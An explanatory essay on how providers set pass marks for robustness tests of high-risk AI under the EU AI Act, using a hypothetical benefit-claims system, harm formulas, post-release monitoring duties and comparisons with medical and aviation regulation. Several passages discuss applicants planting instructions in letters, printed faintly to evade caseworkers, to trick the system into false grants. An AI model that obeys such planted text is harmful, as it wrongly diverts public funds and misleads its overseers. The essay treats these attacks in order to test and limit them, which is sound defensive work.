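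The main argument for general rules is that the same Article 15 has to cover benefit systems, exam graders and medical devices. A limit of 1.5 per cent on wrongful refusals cannot be applied to a device that looks for tumours. Detailed tests also go out of date faster than laws. A list of attacks fixed in 2024 would soon have been incomplete, because attackers keep writing new ones. The EU has long regulated products this way, with broad requirements in the law and technical detail in standards that experts can revise more easily.

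General rules can also improve practice without specifying numbers. In its impact assessment, cited by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission accepted that businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, but it wanted the requirements in law so that "substandard operators" would have to improve their procedures. For example, a company that has never tested its system on damaged scans will have to set a threshold, run a test and sign the report.

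This defence depends on the standards, and the critics are most persuasive on that point. Tamponi and colleagues describe conflicting demands on the people who write them. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors but are still clear enough to guide particular uses, and Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. The formal request M/593 goes further and calls for verifiable specifications, and at least a range of technical options that providers can match to a system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will offer this, because they mostly apply to all sectors. Standards are also under copyright, so an applicant rejected by an AI system might have to pay to read the standards that apply to it.

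Tamponi and colleagues don't want numbers in the Act either. They propose common principles and terms for all systems, plus more specific standards that list the disturbances to test in each field. They also propose a public collection of recommended methods, to which providers could suggest additions. For benefit systems, the specific standard might require tests with poor scans, missing pages, planted instructions and revised forms, and let each authority set limits that fit its applicants. Keeping the collection current would take steady work, and Nolte and colleagues warn that standards can fall behind technology.

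The Act sets no pass marks and doesn't specify how providers should state their own. The first omission is easier to defend, because no single number could suit every high-risk system. But lawmakers could have required every provider to date its thresholds, name the changes it tested, state how many attempts an attacker had, and specify whether each limit applies to the test sample or to future cases. These requirements don't depend on the sector, so the robustness standard could still include them all.

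## How does a test result become a decision to release?

Whether a failure rate is low enough for release depends on the harm the failures would cause. An error rate of 1 per cent may be harmless in a program that sorts incoming post and unacceptable in one that refuses benefit claims. To set an acceptance criterion, somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable and work backwards to a failure rate.

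### Working back from harm to a pass mark

Take one kind of unusual input, such as blurred pages. The harm that the system's failures on it cause in a year is roughly

$$H = N\,q\,p\,(1-c)\,s .$$

Here $N$ is the number of applications a year, $q$ the share with blurred pages, $p$ the rate at which the system fails on them, $c$ the share of those failures that a person catches, and $s$ the harm from each failure that nobody catches. This fits the AI Act's own definition of risk, which in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy combines the probability of harm with its severity. If $B$ is the most harm the authority will accept, the limit on the failure rate is

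$$p \le \frac{B}{N\,q\,(1-c)\,s}.$$

Suppose the authority receives 100,000 applications a year, and 20 per cent have blurred pages. Caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the system's wrongful refusals. Each one they miss leaves a family without money for an average of ten weeks. In the last year without the system, caseworkers wrongly refused 120 of the 20,000 applicants with blurred pages, so families lost 1,200 weeks of benefit. The authority takes that as its ceiling, and the limit is

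$$p \le \frac{1{,}200}{100{,}000\times0.20\times0.40\times10}=1.5\text{ per cent},$$

the figure in the blur test.

The authority could also state its ceiling as a rate. Caseworkers on their own wrongly refused 0.6 per cent of these applicants. Using that rate as the ceiling gives the same limit, $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ per cent, and requires no estimate of how common blur is or how long an appeal takes. If blur rises to 30 per cent of applications, the ceiling of 1,200 weeks lowers the limit to 1.0 per cent, while the rate ceiling keeps it at 1.5 per cent and allows 180 uncaught wrongful refusals a year.

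The catch rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If caseworkers catch 40 per cent of the wrongful refusals instead of 60, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. A caseworker who looks at the same smudged payslip may misread it as the system did, and one who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them. The authority can measure the catch rate by slipping recommendations it knows are wrong into caseworkers' ordinary work. It can use blurred files for this, because clean files could give too high a rate.

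The same method works when the application form changes, since the authority decides when to introduce a new one. Suppose 10,000 applications a year will arrive on the revised form. Caseworkers deciding alone would wrongly refuse 60 of these applicants, or 0.6 per cent. If they catch 70 per cent of the system's wrongful refusals, 30 per cent remain, so the limit is $0.6/0.3$, or 2 per cent.

### Why the calculation fails for an attacker

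The harm from attacks can rise with no change to the system, because attackers choose how often and how they attack. Suppose 50 applicants a year plant an instruction in a letter, and 2 per cent of the instructions work. That makes one false grant a year, and at that frequency even a much higher success rate would look tolerable. But once a letter has worked, its author can sell it to thousands of others. They will copy the text that succeeded, so the success rate can rise as well. They can also print the instruction so faintly that caseworkers miss it, which raises the share of failures that nobody catches.

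The authority can instead limit the damage an attack does before somebody notices. Suppose it checks a random 2 per cent of all grants against the original documents, and this check always exposes a planted instruction. The chance that $k$ false grants all escape the sample is $0.98^k$, which falls below 5 per cent at the 149th false grant, or at the 59th if the authority checks 5 per cent of grants. These figures hold even if the instruction works every time. The authority then has to decide whether it can bear the cost of 149 false grants, which is easier than guessing how many people will cheat.

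A limit on attack success is still useful, because a system that is hard to fool attracts fewer attempts. The harm formula can't provide this limit, but the company could base it on what comparable systems achieve against the same attacker with the same number of attempts. Suppose it sets the limit at 5 per cent for up to 20 attempts per application.

### Three claims, one failure

Suppose the company now tests version 4 of the benefit system. The company wants its limits to hold for future applications as well as the test sample, so it counts a claim as met only if the whole 95 per cent interval is below the limit.

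| Claim | Limit, per cent | Failures | Rate and interval, per cent | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals on blurred pages | 1.5 | 56 of 5,000 | 1.12 (0.85 to 1.45) | Yes |
| Wrongful refusals on the revised form | 2.0 | 41 of 1,000 | 4.10 (2.96 to 5.52) | No |
| Wrongful grants after a planted instruction, up to 20 attempts | 5.0 | 9 of 400 | 2.25 (1.03 to 4.22) | Yes |

The interval for planted instructions applies to the same attacker on other applications. A better attacker could succeed more than 4.22 per cent of the time, so the company should name the attacker model in its report.

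With the revised form, the system would wrongly refuse 4.1 per cent of applicants, or 410 of the 10,000. Caseworkers would miss 123 of these errors, leaving about twice as many wrong refusals as when caseworkers decide alone.

### Fix, narrow, review or withhold

The company could repair the system, for example by telling the language model that the income box on the revised form is for yearly income. It would then need new test applications. Suppose version 4.1 wrongly refuses 10 of another 1,000, or 1.0 per cent, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.83 per cent. That would meet the claim, though about 30 families a year would still be wrongly refused. The company would also have to repeat the tests on blur and planted instructions, because a change meant to improve one behaviour can worsen another, as a software release did with Waymo's cars at school-bus stops.

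Another option is to narrow the intended use to the old form and have the software send revised forms to caseworkers. This works only if the software recognises the revised form, because the 4.1 per cent failure rate still applies to any copies it misses. The company's sales staff would also have to respect the limit, because the Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers promotional material and sales statements as well as the instructions for use. Claiming in a brochure that the system reads any form would undo the restriction.

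The authority could also have a second caseworker check every proposed refusal on the revised form. To cut missed refusals from 123 to 60, the two caseworkers together must catch at least 85 per cent of the errors, or 89 per cent if the true failure rate is at the top of its interval. If the second catches 70 per cent of the errors the first missed, together they catch 91 per cent and miss 37. If both tend to overlook the same errors, and the second catches only half of those the first missed, together they catch 85 per cent and miss about 62. The company would have to measure how many of the first caseworker's missed errors the second catches before relying on this check.

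Withholding the system can also harm families, because caseworkers would continue to decide alone. On blurred pages, they would wrongly refuse about 120 families a year, compared with about 90 for version 4 and the caseworkers together. The table compares the options for applicants who use the revised form.

| Option | Families wrongly refused a year | Annex IV file | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
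| Fix | 30 | The failed and the passed test, the change, the repeated tests | Tested error rates on both forms, and a warning about later ones |
| Narrow | About 60 | The narrower purpose, the failed test, and a test of the software that diverts revised forms | Old form only, and what happens to other forms |
| Add review | 37 to 62 | The failed test, the review procedure and its measured catch rate | A second caseworker must compare each proposed refusal with the payslips |
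| Withhold | 60 | None due for a version that never reaches the market, but worth keeping the reports for the next one | None |

On these numbers, the repair is clearly the best option, but only for this form. When the authority revises the form again, the company will have to retest or use one of the other options.

### Who judges the remaining risk acceptable?

The Act also sets an order for considering these options. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the risk management rules, requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A company that could fix most of the errors by changing one line in the model's instructions would therefore struggle to justify using a printed warning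 or a second caseworker instead.

The residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who decides this. The benefit system needs no outside assessment, so its provider decides, and a national authority may question the decision later.

Passing each test separately does not show that the overall risk is acceptable. An application can be both blurred and on the revised form, and the two faults together can do more damage than the separate results suggest. The errors may also fall mostly on one group. If nearly all 30 families wrongly refused on the revised form are self-employed, the company has to consider that problem separately, because the average does not show it.

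Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9(5) as a version of the safety engineering rule "as low as reasonably practicable". Providers must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and shouldn't deploy a system whose risk is still unacceptable at that point. On this reading, if a better image filter would cut wrongful refusals on blurred pages from 1.12 to 0.80 per cent, sparing about 26 families a year, the company would have to install it unless its cost were grossly disproportionate to that benefit. Version 4 already meets its limit of 1.5 per cent, but meeting the limit doesn't end the duty to improve.

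The wording supports Teichmann only in part. The duty to reduce risks by design extends as far as is "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost, so it could be stricter. But Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable. It favoured amendments to consider reasonableness, costs and benefits, and to involve affected people and regulators more.

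Technical standards won't supply the missing numbers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It does treat the test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file, which would give the provider a natural place to record its limits before testing.

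### What reopens the decision

The estimates behind a release decision can become wrong, so three quantities in the harm formula need monitoring after release: how common the difficult inputs are, how often the system fails on them, and how many failures caseworkers catch. If several offices buy cheaper scanners and the share of applications with blurred pages rises from 20 to 30 per cent, version 4 exceeds the ceiling of 1,200 weeks even though its software has not changed.

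The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Deployers may supply the data. The monitoring plan is part of the Annex IV file. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to systems like the benefit system. The plan for that system could require a monthly count of blurred pages, a second review of a random sample of refusals, and planted errors to measure what share are caught. It should state in advance which figures will trigger a new test.

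A provider that has reason to think a released system doesn't comply must act at once. The European Commission's *Article 20* lists the possible actions: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use at authorities that already have it. The provider must also inform those authorities. If the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the regulator.

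The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The company should therefore preserve a copy of version 4 and its logs before trying a repair.

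Most wrongful refusals would not count as serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. By analogy, the company would have to file a report if its system refused most applicants from one district, perhaps because a large employer there uses an unusual payslip. A rise in wrongful refusals from 1 to 3 per cent, spread across districts, would probably not be reportable, though it could still require corrective action under Article 20.

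Under the same draft, a system malfunctions when it performs worse than its technical documentation states, so the stated figures matter after release as well as before. This gives providers a reason to state modest figures, since a company that promises 75 per cent accuracy will have fewer malfunctions than one that promises 93. Buyers can counter this incentive by comparing the systems' instructions for use.

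artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the same site's *Article 20* dates corrective action for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament gives the later date for the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems in general, so providers probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

A substantial modification also reopens the release decision, because it requires a new conformity assessment. If the company had limited version 4 to the old form and later wanted to add the revised one, it could face a full reassessment unless it had planned for new forms in the first assessment.

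### What an audit of the decision should contain

An outside auditor would want to check each of these steps, but there is no settled list of what such an audit involves. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to draw one up by screening 2,890 records, keeping 74 studies and deriving 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026 they asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2 per cent were in agreement, and at least three quarters of the practitioners agreed with 41 of the 43 requirements. After comments from two practitioners, the researchers added a 44th, still unrated requirement on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

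An audit should state what result counts as acceptable, and consult experts before settling this. It should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor. A named person must be responsible for deciding whether a system may stay in use when a problem can't be fully solved. The final report should list the residual risks. Owotogbe and colleagues also want a new assessment when data, users, attacks, models or conditions of use change. This goes further than the Act's rule on substantial modifications because it covers changes outside the system, such as a new kind of attack, which can make an old result worthless.

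Practitioners rated the requirements as sensible, but no one has yet tried them in a real audit, so it is unknown whether an audit built on them would catch more bad systems. Because practitioners approved nearly all 44, the survey gives little help to a small firm that has the resources for only ten. The database search accepted only studies that mentioned practitioners or similar groups along with interviews or surveys, so it may have missed purely technical work.

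A completed checklist also doesn't show whether a failure rate is acceptable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks. Its seven checks for robustness include stress tests, attack tests and a way to hand control to a person. An assessor can confirm that the company did all of this without learning whether a 4.1 per cent failure rate on the revised form is too high.

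### Medicine, aviation and AI laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle some later release decisions in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make to the AI, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for acceptance criteria in the plan and recommends against releasing an update that fails them. The manufacturer still proposes the criteria, but the FDA sees them before the test results exist. A similar plan for the benefit system could list new forms as an expected change, with a test on 1,000 applications and a limit of 2 per cent.

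In aviation, regulators set limits on how often failures may occur. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and less harmful failures may happen more often. No test could demonstrate the strictest figure, because by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years in one aircraft. For software, regulators therefore look at how rigorously the developers worked, and demand more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

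In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The rules build on its earlier guidance, under which developers of machine-learning systems define the conditions the system will operate in and show that their data cover those conditions. A gap in the data can therefore delay approval even if the system has made no errors in tests.

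AI laboratories mostly set their own standards and judge their own results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets capability thresholds in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Evidence that the safeguards work can include the results of attempts to jailbreak the model. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to release the model.

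### Should providers set their own pass marks?

A provider usually knows its system better than outsiders do, so it can set pass marks that fit the harm at stake. But it also has a reason to relax them when they become expensive. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included announcing the change. Even with such conditions, a company under pressure to sell is poorly placed to decide how much harm other people should bear.

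A fixed external failure rate leads to different amounts of harm in different places. Suppose the law allowed every benefit system to wrongly refuse 1.5 per cent of applicants with blurred pages. At an authority where caseworkers catch 80 per cent of the errors, 0.3 per cent of these applicants would still be wrongly refused. Where caseworkers catch 20 per cent, the figure would be 1.2 per cent, twice the rate for caseworkers working without the system. Aviation can use common numbers more easily because a crash does much the same harm everywhere, and because regulators have long accident records and inspect the evidence themselves.

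It would be better for an outside body to set the acceptable harm and for the provider to derive the failure rate from it. A standard for benefit systems could require that the system and the caseworkers together wrongly refuse no more applicants than caseworkers do alone. If caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 0.6 per cent, the limit on the system's failure rate would be 3 per cent at the authority that catches 80 per cent of the system's errors and 0.75 per cent at the one that catches 20 per cent. This rule would be too lenient where caseworkers already make many mistakes, so the standard would also need to cap the caseworker error rate used as the baseline.

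No such rule is possible for attacks, because nobody can predict how often they will occur. An outside body could instead specify the attacker, including what it knows and how many attempts it gets, and update that specification as attacks improve. Providers would then have to publish their success rates against the same attacker, so an authority choosing between two benefit systems could compare them.
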